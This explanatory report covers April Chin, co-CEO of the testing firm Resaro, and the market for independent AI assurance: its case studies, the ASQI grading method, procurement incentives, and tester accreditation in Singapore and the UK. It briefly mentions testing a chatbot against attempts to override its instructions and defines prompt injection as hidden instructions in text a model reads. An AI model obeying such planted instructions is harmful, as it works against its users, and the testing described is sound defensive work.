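# April Chin on building an AI assurance market and industry

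## Who is April Chin, and what has she said about AI assurance?

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets the expectations of those who rely on it. A company can assure its own system or pay an outside firm to do it. Such firms are still scarce, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes the supply of technical testing as "nascent". The foundation, which promotes AI testing, is a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator.

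April Chin is co-CEO of one of these firms, Resaro, which has headquarters in Singapore and Munich. She argues publicly that independent testing helps organisations adopt AI. Her few published statements consist of quotations in company announcements, an opening note for a conference, an interview, an article on deepfakes and some remarks to Singapore's press and regulator.

### From the civil service to a testing firm

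Chin spent more than a decade in Singapore's Administrative Service, the corps that fills the top posts in the country's civil service. She began working on AI in 2019 at BasisAI, a start-up. According to IAPP's *April Chin*, a speaker biography from an association of privacy professionals, she led projects there that turned AI governance frameworks into procedures for business and technology teams. These frameworks set out principles, such as fairness or human oversight, that are hard to turn into something an engineer can measure. She is also a fellow at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy and an adviser at the Chandler Institute of Governance.

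Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, links the later steps of Chin's career. According to a short newsletter item, Techzi's *Ex-Temasek Execs Join AI Safety Startup Resaro.ai*, she came to Resaro from Aicadium, a Temasek unit that bought BasisAI. She joined Liu Feng Yuan, who had started BasisAI and co-founded Resaro. Techzi found Resaro's ties to Temasek unclear, but Chia (2025) said in *Welcome address by Chia Song Hwee, Deputy CEO of Temasek* that Temasek set up Resaro, having noticed a potential demand for AI assurance as early as 2019.

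According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Resaro sells four services: technical evaluation of AI models before or after a company buys or builds them, stress tests to find the point at which a model fails, advice on managing AI risk, and training for executives and engineers. It also sells software, including a product listed by IMDA (2025) that generates fake video, audio, images and text so that customers can test their deepfake detectors. Chin's co-CEO, Olly Salzmann, is a former Deloitte partner who joined when the company opened its Munich office (Resaro, 2025). Resaro describes its subject as "dual-use" AI, which usually means technology with both civilian and military uses. Later in 2025, it hired its chief technology officer from the German defence company Rheinmetall.

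Resaro earns fees from testing, so it gains whenever a buyer decides that a vendor's own figures are not enough. Chin has argued for that view in nearly all her public statements.

### What a test involves: the X-ray reader

National Healthcare Group, which runs public clinics in Singapore, was deciding whether to use Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that picks out abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists can look at those first. Radiologists read every chest X-ray from the group's polyclinics, and patients had to wait for the reading before they could go home or on to further tests. The group brought in Resaro to find out whether the program would work in its clinics, and Resaro recounts the work in *Evaluating the use of AI in the deployment setting*. The healthcare group is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use. Resaro's work is third-party testing because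 it had not built the program and was not going to use it.

The method appears in a case study on the UK government's website, *Evaluating the Performance & Robustness of an AI System for Chest X-ray (CXR) Assessments* (2024). The clinics wanted to sort images first into normal and abnormal, then sort the abnormal ones into critical and non-critical. Resaro ran the program on X-rays from Singapore healthcare facilities and measured its sensitivity (the share of abnormal images it flags) and its specificity (the share of normal images it leaves alone). The program flags an image when the image's score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more illness but also sends more healthy patients' images to the front of the queue. Resaro advised on where to set the threshold.

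The mix of patients also matters. Suppose a program flags 90% of abnormal X-rays and correctly passes 90% of normal ones. On a test set of 1,000 images, half of them abnormal, it produces 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so nine alarms in ten are right. In a clinic where only 100 patients in 1,000 have anything wrong, it produces 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so only half are right. Resaro therefore reweighted its results to match the patients the clinics were likely to see. It also compared the program it was testing with experienced radiologists, and tested it on images with the kinds of fault that medical staff had confirmed were typical.

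The program did fairly well. Resaro found it robust overall, though some kinds of image fault affected it more than others. Resaro found no sign of bias between men and women, but performance differed between age groups, and it recommended further work to find out why. It also warned that the reweighting relied on assumptions about how common each finding is, and asked for a larger and more varied set of images next time. The healthcare group planned a pilot at one clinic from October 2024 to August 2025. Resaro published no sensitivity or specificity figures in the case study, so outside readers can't check its findings.

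A standard is an agreed document that sets out what to measure or how to work, so that people can compare results. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets a standard. For example, an auditor could certify that the X-ray program's maker follows ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation is a formal finding that the auditor or tester is competent. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) announced an accreditation scheme for ISO/IEC 42001, starting on 17 February 2025.

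None of this paperwork can show the clinic whether the program works on its patients; only a test of the program can. A vendor could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell a program that misses tumours, because the certificate covers the vendor's management and not the program's readings. Accreditation likewise shows only that a tester is able to test.

### Her statements, 2024 to 2026

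Chin's earliest published remark is probably in an undated announcement, made after May 2024, in which Resaro described its work with the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation distributes free, open-source software for testing AI, and Resaro was contributing tests and trying out new versions. Chin called such tools "a key part of levelling the playing field for AI companies". She did not explain how, but presumably a small developer that cannot afford to build its own tests can run the same free ones as a large competitor.

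On 10 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Singapore's digital minister Josephine Teo announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired testing firms with companies that use generative AI. In an article translated by Resaro (2025), the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* reported Chin's view that the pilot would let Resaro reach a broader market and meet a growing demand for assurance, though she gave no figures for that demand. She said the aim was "to accelerate AI adoption" by giving organisations technical evidence about the performance, safety and security of their applications.

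Temasek and Resaro held an AI Assurance Forum in Singapore on 26 May 2025 for 35 people from industry, government, academia and civil society. In *Opening note by April Chin, Co-CEO of Resaro*, Chin (2025) recalled working with data scientists and engineers five years earlier on her first AI testing framework. She compared the process to the song in which a couple quarrel over how to pronounce "potato". One side wanted the machine learning to be interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can follow why it produces a given output, and the other side insisted that it already was. She concluded that "a potato is a potato no matter how you pronounce it", because everyone wanted innovative and trustworthy AI, and that assurance had to bridge the technical, business and governance worlds. She defined assurance as the techniques, processes and practices that give confidence that AI systems "function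 as intended".

The forum also led to a report, which Resaro presented as a synthesis of themes and tensions and "not as a consensus document". The participants spoke under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Nothing in the report can therefore be treated as Chin's own opinion.

Chin also connects technical work with governance in her shorter remarks. When the Munich office opened, she looked forward to testing that could "travel across jurisdictions and bridge governance and technical teams". When Resaro announced a partnership with Temus, a digital services company that Temasek also established, she said the partnership would connect technical testing with governance requirements and business adoption.

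In November 2025 the podcast ragTech asked her to explain assurance without using the words "safety", "alignment", "monitoring", "governance" or "risk". In ragTech's *Demystifying AI Assurance* (2025), she described it as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI solution meets "the expectations of your stakeholders". She couldn't use the word "safety", so its absence doesn't indicate her priorities. The change from May is still interesting, because a system can function as its builder intended and disappoint the nurse who uses it, which would be a failure under the November wording. The Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* uses the same three verbs but applies them to a system's "trustworthiness". The partnership, a non-profit body of companies, academics and civil society groups, publishes a series of reports on assurance with Resaro.

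The same interview covered the people Resaro serves. Operators use the AI system in their daily work, engineers build it, and practitioners make sure that the organisation uses it properly and complies with its obligations. In the X-ray case, these would be something like the radiologists, the program's developers and the clinic's compliance staff. Chin said that operators and practitioners want results without broken guardrails but usually lack technical training. She presented ASQI, Resaro's method for grading an AI system on separate quality indicators, as a way for them to state what they expect instead of just hoping that a "black box" will perform.

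Chin spoke most fully about buying and selling AI in December 2025, in IMDA's *Trust Is the Deciding Factor for Disruptive Tech Startups in Singapore* (2025). No AI system is completely accurate, she said, so a business customer will always ask, "if I buy your product, what residual risks remain?" The customer also wants to know which of those risks the vendor has dealt with and which the customer must manage. She gave the example of a computer vision model trained on American or British data, with a claimed accuracy of 99%. Such a model would generalise poorly to Singapore's multiracial population, and buyers would find out after signing the contract. She added that some of Resaro's clients had realised only at the production stage that they were not ready to accept the risks. She recommended starting early and fitting the amount of testing to each stage, which she said would "unblock procurement".

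The 99% model seems to be an illustration, since Chin named no product. The X-ray case only partly supports her reasoning. Resaro gave the same reason for testing that program, that a vendor's figures may not hold locally, but found it good enough to try in a clinic. The case supports local testing as a source of reassurance, but it is weak evidence that imported systems commonly fail.

Chin also praised Spark, the regulator's programme for young technology companies, in the IMDA article because its checks reassure buyers that a vendor will still exist in a few years. Resaro is a Spark company, which gives it priority with Singapore government buyers. She said vendors like to win a first client in Singapore as "an indirect trust mark", but that Singapore had to be clearer about what makes its frameworks distinctive if it wanted to export them.

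Two later items add little on assurance itself. In her article *Turning Deepfakes Against Themselves*, Chin described almost falling for a scam call with a convincing voice, and called deepfakes a problem for society as well as for technology. In May 2026, when Singapore announced a scheme to accredit AI testers, she welcomed accreditation partly for the "common vocabulary" it would help establish, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

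### Help for the buyer, or a check on the seller

Chin appears to believe that assurance helps organisations adopt AI, and that the first obstacle to assurance is the lack of a common language. A buyer who knows a system's weaknesses can plan for them and still buy it. But people cannot commission a useful test until the engineer, the manager and the compliance officer agree on what they are asking for.

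Chin's evidence for the language problem is mostly her own experience. Resaro (2026) and the Partnership on AI put the absence of a shared language first among six obstacles in a joint report, but Resaro's own report is hardly independent confirmation. The potato comparison also has a weakness, because two people who pronounce the word differently still mean the same vegetable, while an engineer and a doctor may both say "interpretable" and want different things. The engineer may be able to list the image features that drove a diagnosis when the doctor wants a medical reason for it. Better vocabulary would expose that disagreement but not settle it. Chin partly acknowledges this in her forum note, where she asks participants to understand why they diverge on "values, priorities, assumptions and risk appetites".

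In Chin's picture, the clinic commissions the test of the X-ray program, decides what result is good enough, and uses it to choose. In a different tradition, regulators impose the test. The program must pass before anyone may sell it, and an official body sets the pass mark. Singapore leaves a good deal of room for Chin's approach because, as Lim explains in *Assurance as Infrastructure*, it has no overarching AI law and relies on existing legislation for particular domains.

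One reason to let the buyer decide is that the buyer knows the setting. No regulator can try a program on the patients of every clinic, and the right threshold depends on how many radiologists the clinic employs. But the buyer may ask for little or nothing, while other people suffer from the errors. Chin's word "stakeholders" could include patients, but the operators, engineers and practitioners in her November interview all work for the organisations that build or use the system.

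The two approaches can coexist, since the same test results could go to a purchasing manager and to a regulator, and Chin has never presented testing as a substitute for law. In her published remarks, she has not said whether the law should require third-party testing, what a test should cost, or who should pay for it. She also has not said how a tester stays independent when the vendor is the client, who is liable when a system passes and then does harm, or what an accrediting body should demand of firms like hers. She may have addressed some of these questions when speaking. She discussed AI testing on CNA's *Singapore Tonight* in 2025, according to Resaro (2025), and in May 2026 she joined a minister for a conversation at a closed-door roundtable. Resaro reported the minister's remarks from the roundtable but none of Chin's.

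## Why do buyers seldom ask for independent tests, and what could procurement change?

Chin expects business customers to ask what risks remain in an AI product, but most seem to settle for less. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* (May 2026) tries to explain why. Resaro led the writing, so the argument is mainly Resaro's.

An organisation that buys an AI system has usually seen a demonstration, heard the vendor's claims and read a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models. Resaro argues that none of this reliably predicts how the system will behave in daily use. Many buyers don't realise how little they know, and they rush because they fear falling behind competitors. They then struggle to tell which vendors have spent money on reliability, so those vendors earn nothing extra for it.

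Resaro often compares buying AI with buying a car. In *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)*, Resaro's chief trust officer, Sebastian Hallensleben (2025), imagined a dealer who answers every question about speed, safety and fuel by saying that the car is fantastic. A real car buyer would expect a stopping distance and a crash-test rating, measured by someone with no stake in the sale. An AI vendor that can't supply the equivalent "loses nothing", according to the 2026 report.

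Participants at a workshop run by techUK, the British technology trade body, said that buyers rarely request model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its performance, because few procurement staff can interpret them, Wired-Gov reported. In 2024 the UK government found that customers' poor understanding of AI risks and the value of assurance was limiting demand for assurance.

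The *Pathways* report lists six difficulties that have kept AI from getting an equivalent of crash-test ratings. One is the lack of a common language, which Chin also complains about. People who agree on terms must still decide how to measure something like "fairness", and a chatbot needs a different measurement from a hiring tool. Benchmarks leave out the conditions of real use, so a medical transcription program that did well on studio recordings may struggle with accents and interruptions. Vendors also tune their products to the benchmarks. Tests designed for one organisation are more realistic, but they are expensive and their results are hard to compare. Somebody also has to decide what result is good enough for each use. Finally, developers often see safety and fairness as detracting from performance.

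Resaro's own testing gives some support to the point about benchmarks. In its work for Tookitaki, which sells software to fight financial crime, Resaro found that the same language model could pass or fail tests for made-up statements depending on the prompts and subject matter it was used with, which a score for the model alone would not have shown.

### A market for lemons

These difficulties explain why good tests are hard to make, but they don't fully explain why buyers fail to ask for them. *The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, helps explain this. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, American slang for a bad car, but the buyer doesn't. The buyer therefore offers a price suited to an average car, which is too low for the owners of good ones, so they stop selling. Resaro's report doesn't mention Akerlof, but its complaint about unrewarded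 quality is very close to his argument.

In an example with invented numbers, half of the AI systems on the market are good, and each is worth 100 to a buyer and costs its vendor 80 to supply. The other half are weak, and each is worth 40 and costs 20. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay the average value, 70. Vendors of good systems would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave the market, and buyers who notice this will then pay only 40.

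If a reliable test is available and costs the vendor 10, a good vendor passes, sells at 100 and keeps 10 after paying for the system and the test. Weak vendors have no reason to apply, and buyers can assume that anything untested is weak.

This result depends on weak systems rarely passing the test. Suppose the test passes every good system but also one weak system in three, and that every weak vendor applies. For every three good systems that pass, one weak one does too, so a system that passes is worth (3 × 100 + 40) ÷ 4, or 85, on average. Good vendors need 90 to cover their costs, so they leave the market again. With these numbers, they can stay only if the test passes no more than one weak system in five. An unreliable test can therefore be almost as useless as no test, which is one reason for governments to accredit testers.

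If a reliable test brings good vendors back at a profit, as the model implies, Resaro has to explain why they aren't already eager to buy one. Perhaps the available tests cost too much or convince too few people. Another possible explanation fits Resaro's own description of buyers better. Akerlof's buyers know they can't tell good systems from weak ones, so they offer less. Suppose instead that buyers believe the demonstration and pay 100 for everything. The good vendor earns 20 without any test and the weak one earns 80, so neither has a reason to pay a tester. The buyer who ends up with a weak system loses 60 and may not find out for months. In that market, a better test won't sell until buyers start to doubt demonstrations.

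### How ASQI grades a system

Resaro addresses the measurement problem with the AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI), which starts from the system's intended use. Managers, engineers and compliance staff agree on what the system must do and under what conditions, and write this as a set of plain-language quality indicators. One indicator might measure how accurate the answers are, and another how well the system resists manipulation. The 2026 report recommends about fifteen indicators, while Hallensleben's 2025 article suggested about two dozen.

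Engineers then link each indicator to automated tests. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes an earlier project for Singapore Airlines that illustrates what such a test involves. The airline's website had an assistant that searched the company's own documents and used a language model to write an answer from what it found, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Resaro and the airline compiled 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were wholly synthetic, and the rest were the airline's own test questions, altered with changes such as misspellings and synonyms.

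Language models split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the correct answer. Suppose a traveller needs a visa and a passport valid for six months, and the assistant mentions the visa, omits the passport requirement and invents a fee. Half of its claims are right, so its precision is 50%. It supplied half of the necessary facts, so its recall is also 50%. Resaro combined the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is again 50% here. The method is easy to repeat, but a mistake by the judging model becomes a mistake in the score.

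A score card turns such figures into grades, from A for the state of the art to E for inadequate. The deployer decides which grades are acceptable. A chatbot open to the public might need a B for resisting manipulation, while a D might be enough for one that only staff can use. ASQI gives no overall grade, because combining the grades could let an A for speed hide an E for accuracy.

In 2026 the interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg, a German state, used ASQI before launching a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about its crime figures. The ministry had for years published these figures as a PDF of several hundred pages. An election was weeks away, so an invented figure could have caused real trouble. Resaro tested the chatbot on twelve indicators covering accuracy, robustness, safety, security and efficiency. The robustness tests included odd spellings and questions outside the chatbot's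 subject, and the security tests included attempts to override its instructions.

The twelve grades were the main part of the recommendation to the minister, who had to decide whether to launch the chatbot. Ministry staff could also look at individual prompts to see where the chatbot failed and whether the failure mattered. The minister approved the launch, and Resaro says the chatbot has performed as expected since. Euro Security's *Police crime statistics for 2025* confirms that the state's new security platform has a chatbot for explaining the figures. Resaro's account describes how the decision was made, but it leaves out the grades and what results the ministry would have rejected, so readers can learn very little about how good the chatbot is.

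The second case is more revealing because the test found a fault. An unnamed legal research platform had a tool that answered lawyers' questions from case law and legislation. The tool is probably LawNet AI, built by the Singapore Academy of Law, since Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes testing LawNet AI for the same three concerns, which were correct answers, leaks of confidential information and consistency. The tool scored high on faithfulness, meaning that the documents it retrieved supported its claims, but it often missed the most relevant documents in its database. A lawyer could have received an answer with genuine citations and no mention of the leading case. Engineers who knew only that some answers were incomplete might have spent weeks adjusting the language model instead of fixing the search.

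The *Pathways* report again gives no figures, only "high" and "low". In *Grounding Legal Research*, Resaro concluded that general-purpose synthetic data and testing pipelines don't suit specialised fields. In law, for example, newer decisions can supersede older cases, and a small change in how a question is framed can change the right answer. If every field needs its own experts to prepare the questions, the automated testing at scale that ASQI promises will save less than Resaro hopes.

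Resaro also overstates its case when it calls trustworthiness and performance "the same thing". It admits in the same report that accuracy and explainability can conflict, and that no system will excel on every dimension. Buyers would hardly need ASQI's fifteen separate grades if the qualities they measure always rose together. Resaro needed only the weaker claim, which is true, that an unreliable system also performs badly. Buyers should still expect trade-offs, since a chatbot that refuses more questions may be safer but less useful.

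According to the report, ASQI is being prepared for standardisation at ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI's *MTS AI Working Group* describes a group that already writes methods for testing and auditing AI systems, but it doesn't mention ASQI, and Resaro doesn't say which ETSI group has the proposal. If ETSI adopts ASQI, Resaro will be selling tests against a standard it wrote, which will give it a head start over its rivals.

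Resaro can reply that *ASQI Engineer*, its software for running the tests and applying the score cards, is open-source. The software comes with a draft score card for customer chatbots, and outsiders can contribute their own. Resaro can also say that companies often propose standards and that the process gives competitors a chance to object. These are fair replies, but open code doesn't show that anyone else has adopted the method. The OECD catalogue, which includes the software without vetting it, lists no use cases.

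A successful ASQI would also face the problem Resaro sees in benchmarks, because vendors will tune their products to the tests once they know which ones produce an A. A tester could publish the method and keep the questions secret, but outsiders would then have less to scrutinise.

### Regulation, liability and insurance

A better testing method doesn't give anybody a reason to pay for it. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published in March 2026, lists regulation, liability and market expectations as the drivers of demand. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, summarises why these have created so little demand: regulators' expectations are unclear, companies know too little about AI risks or assurance, and they worry about exposing proprietary systems. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, adds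 that model developers have their own testing teams. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance.

Pratt also reports a poll from a workshop on assurance that the partnership co-hosted in Glasgow. Of those attending, 52% named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. When asked what would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as registers of AI uses and reports of incidents, a difference of about four people. People who attend a workshop on AI assurance are also likely to work in it or care about it, so it isn't surprising that they think demand is too low. The poll is some evidence of what specialists favour, but it provides almost no evidence of what buyers want.

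The specialists' preference for legislation makes sense, because a law can require the check. Resaro's *Procuring Third-Party AI Solutions* points out to prospective customers that New York City requires employers that use AI in hiring to have the technology audited every year. Assurance providers told the DRCF, a forum of British digital regulators, that reputation was their customers' main reason for buying, but that foreign laws were becoming more important. Laws can also be withdrawn. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) noted that the US federal government had been instructed to review and rescind rules that might hold back American competitiveness.

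A company that expects to be held liable for its AI system's mistakes has a reason to look for them before launch. Air Canada denied responsibility after its chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discount, and lost in court, a case that Hallensleben discussed in Sifted's *Quality is key*. Some reformers would also reward testing with legal protection. A Californian bill, SB 813, proposed to shield developers from certain lawsuits if independent panels had approved their models. According to Wahl, the Partnership on AI sees the appeal but doubts that this would share the risk fairly between developers and the public while the science of testing is so immature. That doubt seems right, because if a test lets through one weak system in three, the law would shield the developers of those systems too, and the people harmed would bear the loss.

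Insurance could turn liability into a regular premium. An insurer that can tell careful companies from careless ones will charge the careful ones less, and a test then pays for itself if it costs less than the discount. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026), who now works for an AI insurer, reports that insurers paid for electrical safety standards and, after the Second World War, funded crashworthiness ratings for cars. But Trout also reports that some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because written findings could become evidence of negligence.

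The partnership expects insurance to help eventually but doesn't think it is ready. Insurers need good measurements of AI risk before they can price it, but the assurance industry hopes that business from insurers will pay for developing those measurements. Insurance also mainly covers harms that somebody can sue over.

Trout's history is also relevant to Resaro's favourite comparison, which is with car crash ratings. Insurers helped to pay for those ratings; motorists didn't get them by questioning dealers more closely. Resaro itself reports that the car market needed regulatory mandates and decades of work. The comparison describes well what AI buyers lack, but it does little to show that they could get it through individual demands.

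### What a purchase contract could require

Some buyers already ask for evidence. Synthesia sells software for making videos with AI avatars, and its head of corporate affairs, Voica, writes in *Audits, not essays* that large customers ask the company to prove that its controls have been audited. Voica says the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Synthesia obtained in 2024 sped up sales considerably. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but it counts against the claim that vendors lose nothing by having no evidence.

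A management certificate is no substitute for a test of the product. Buyers probably ask for the certificate because a procurement officer can put "ISO/IEC 42001" in a questionnaire without knowing how to evaluate a model. No test of system quality has a name that buyers can cite in the same way yet. This may be the best argument for making something like ASQI a standard, regardless of who wrote it.

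Hallensleben told Sifted that procurement departments already know how to invite proposals for a product with certain features and compare them. For AI, they lack comparable answers. A hospital buying an X-ray program could list its indicators and minimum grades in the invitation, then have one tester run every bidder's program on the same unseen images. That would be much more useful than letting each bidder choose its own tester, since bidders could shop around for an easy test. It would also give vendors that want the contract a reason to open their systems to the tester.

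Governments could make asking for independent tests normal, because they buy a lot and can apply one rule across many departments. The Partnership on AI recommends that they review their procurement rules with assurance in mind. Wahl reports a gradual version, in which independent assurance first counts in a bidder's favour and becomes a condition of bidding once the market has matured. An immediate requirement would favour large vendors that can afford the test, and there might be too few testers to meet demand.

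The Baden-Württemberg ministry shows that a public buyer can commission a test and use it, but Resaro mentions no rule requiring the ministry to do so. British plans have been more modest. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the government intended to build a tool called AI Management Essentials into its procurement policy. The tool is a self-assessment of how an organisation manages AI, so a vendor could complete it without any outsider examining its product.

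A rule would also depend on the skills of the officials who apply it. Imperial College London found that British defence and security bodies want third-party assurance partly because they lack the skills to check suppliers' claims. Confusion about what assurers offer, barriers to sharing information and slow procurement make that assurance harder to obtain. Officials who can't read a model card may also be unable to specify a good test, and could accept a document because of its title.

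Buyers could at least ask for more than one test. Assurers told Pratt that customers request monitoring after launch less than any other service, although vendors can change a system after the sale and users may ask it things that nobody tested. A contract could require the vendor to announce every significant change and let the buyer repeat the original tests before accepting the change.

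## How do Singapore, the UK and the EU try to make AI testers trustworthy?

Buyers who do ask for a test also have trouble choosing a tester. A clinic that can't judge an X-ray program usually can't judge the firm that offers to test it either, because careless and careful testers may deliver similar-looking reports. When Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced a scheme for accrediting testers in May 2026, she said that companies naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?", according to Md Nur's *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*. The AI Verify Foundation, which runs the scheme, said that capable firms are hard to identify because there is no clear definition of a qualified tester, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026).

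The market for testers can therefore fail like Akerlof's market for used cars. Rigorous testing takes longer and costs more, and a buyer who can't tell how rigorous a test is will tend to choose the cheaper firm. A vendor that pays for its own test may even prefer a lenient one.

### Singapore accredits the firm

Chin argued for accreditation on stage in Singapore the same week. In AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026), she said it brings an "independent body of evidence" about how an AI product was built and how it will perform in the real world. She also hoped for a "common vocabulary" that would include a definition of a trustworthy product.

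The scheme, the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP), offers less than that. Under the terms the AI Verify Foundation published before the launch, accreditation shows that a firm can competently test for a documented set of risks. It does not certify any AI system as safe, and the buyer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk. The evidence Chin described has to come from a test by an accredited firm, and even then a tester who sees only a system's outputs will learn little about how it was built. Chin was speaking briefly and may have meant the whole process, from accrediting the tester to running the test and producing the evidence. Her point about vocabulary is easier to defend, because if accredited firms all have to justify their tests against the same guidelines, "robustness" is more likely to mean the same thing in different reports.

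Singapore let testers practise before it accredited any of them. The Global AI Assurance Pilot of February 2025 brought together 16 testers and 17 companies from ten industries, according to an announcement on PR Newswire. A main finding was that risks depend heavily on the industry, language and culture in which a system is used, so the organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout. Resaro reached a similar conclusion about legal research.

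The foundation and IMDA then expanded the pilot into the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Launches New Tools to Help Businesses Protect Data and Deploy AI*. By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies. The latest group of 13 applications included a chatbot that helps junior doctors look up medication doses and another that offers children early emotional support.

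The total of 30 seems to combine these 13 with the pilot's 17. If so, the Sandbox attracted fewer applications than the pilot, which doesn't suggest fast-growing demand, although the organisers may have limited the numbers. Thirty is also a small base for national testing norms. Still, these were real products, and the organisers could learn from them what a competent test involves.

AI TAP has now accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced them on 14 October 2026, as reported in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The scheme is for companies that sell testing of generative AI applications. Assessors compare the tests a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models. They also look at its track record, finances,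 capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore, and check that it can do what it advertises. The foundation charges no fee, and accreditation lasts 12 months.

The short accreditation term makes sense because the guidelines keep changing. On the day of the first accreditations, IMDA released another starter kit, this one for testing AI agents. Testers who use it check whether an agent reached the right result, which tools it used and whether it stayed within its permissions, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. The foundation can update its requirements to match the new guidelines when firms apply for renewal.

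Ng stressed that accreditation covers specific competencies and doesn't mean that a firm can test every type of AI system. A hospital presumably can't use Resaro's accreditation to judge the firm's work on the X-ray reader, which sorts images and isn't generative AI. The terms also exclude changes made after a test, problems that arise when a system connects to other companies' software, and "deployment differences". That last exclusion is awkward for Chin, whose example of a vision model trained on foreign data was about such differences. A good tester will still try to reproduce the buyer's conditions, but the buyer can't rely on the accreditation for that work.

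### Resaro's place in the foundation

Resaro is a premier member of the foundation that accredited it and contributes to the foundation's software. The foundation also invites the firms it accredits to help shape the standards and introduces them to potential customers.

The foundation belongs to a regulator, not the testing industry. It earns no fees from applicants, so it has no direct financial reason to approve a weak one, and every firm must apply again after a year. But the terms published before the launch include no rule on conflicts of interest and no separate procedure for applicants that are members. They provide for "an independent accreditation process" without explaining who is independent of whom.

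The published criteria for testers also leave out independence. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, another testing firm, told the May audience that accreditation would let firms prove their competence, independence and consistency. The criteria cover competence and, to some extent, consistency, but they don't address testers who are hired by the vendor and hope to be hired again.

There is no sign that the foundation favoured Resaro, which had relevant experience from its work for Singapore Airlines and others. But outsiders can't tell how demanding the assessment was. In May the foundation named six interested firms, and five of them were the first to receive accreditation. Perhaps only well-prepared firms applied early. But in the lemons example, a test helped good vendors only if few weak ones passed, and the same is true of accreditation for testers. The foundation could remove much of the doubt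 by publishing how many applicants it turns down and letting an outside panel decide whether to accredit the foundation's own members.

AI TAP also has some competition from CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit that now accredits firms that test the security of generative AI. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, ordinary security testers may never have encountered attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Salivio (2026) reported in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* that CREST's first four firms include Swarmnetics from Singapore. None of AI TAP's five firms is among them. Singaporean buyers may therefore have to work out what two different labels mean, but they can also compare AI TAP with a second accreditor.

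### The UK starts with people

In 2021 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a roadmap, hoping for a thriving AI assurance ecosystem by December 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (June 2026) reported an appetite for assurance but said the profession "to deliver it credibly" does not yet exist.

The government had published a second plan in September 2025, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The roadmap found that none of the existing certificates in AI assurance skills came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

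DSIT considered three ways to raise quality. One was for the government to encourage certification of the processes that assurers use, such as a particular method for auditing bias. Customers would then know what they were buying, and British firms could sell more easily abroad. But certification is slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average. A certificate might also suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't, and make it harder for a firm to improve the method later.

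Another option was to accredit the firms, as Singapore has since done, but DSIT thought the market was too young. Assurance firms do such different work that it would be hard to write requirements that fit them all, and there were few standards for an accreditor to apply.

DSIT chose to start with professional certification or registration for individuals. Firms could then show that they employ qualified people, and newcomers would have a clearer way into a field where employers struggle to find staff who understand both machine learning and law. Another advantage, which DSIT doesn't mention, is that good judgement stays useful when testing methods change. Someone who has learned to ask whether the test images resemble the clinic's patients can ask the same question about next year's system.

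But DSIT's objection to certifying processes also applies to certifying people. If specialists disagree about how to measure fairness, examiners have no agreed answer to mark against. DSIT partly accepts this. It says setting up a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature", and it wants to agree on ethics and skills first. Certification would probably begin with auditing, a relatively mature part of the field.

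The government launched a consortium in June 2026 to do this job for an initial year. BCS, the chartered institute for IT professionals, leads it. Other members include the standards body BSI, UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. The consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information assurers need from their clients. A register is the likely way for people to show that they follow the code, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, but the choice between certification and registration is still open, so buyers do not yet have a list of assurers to consult. In September 2026 all three pieces of work were under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), and the field still had no agreed skills framework.

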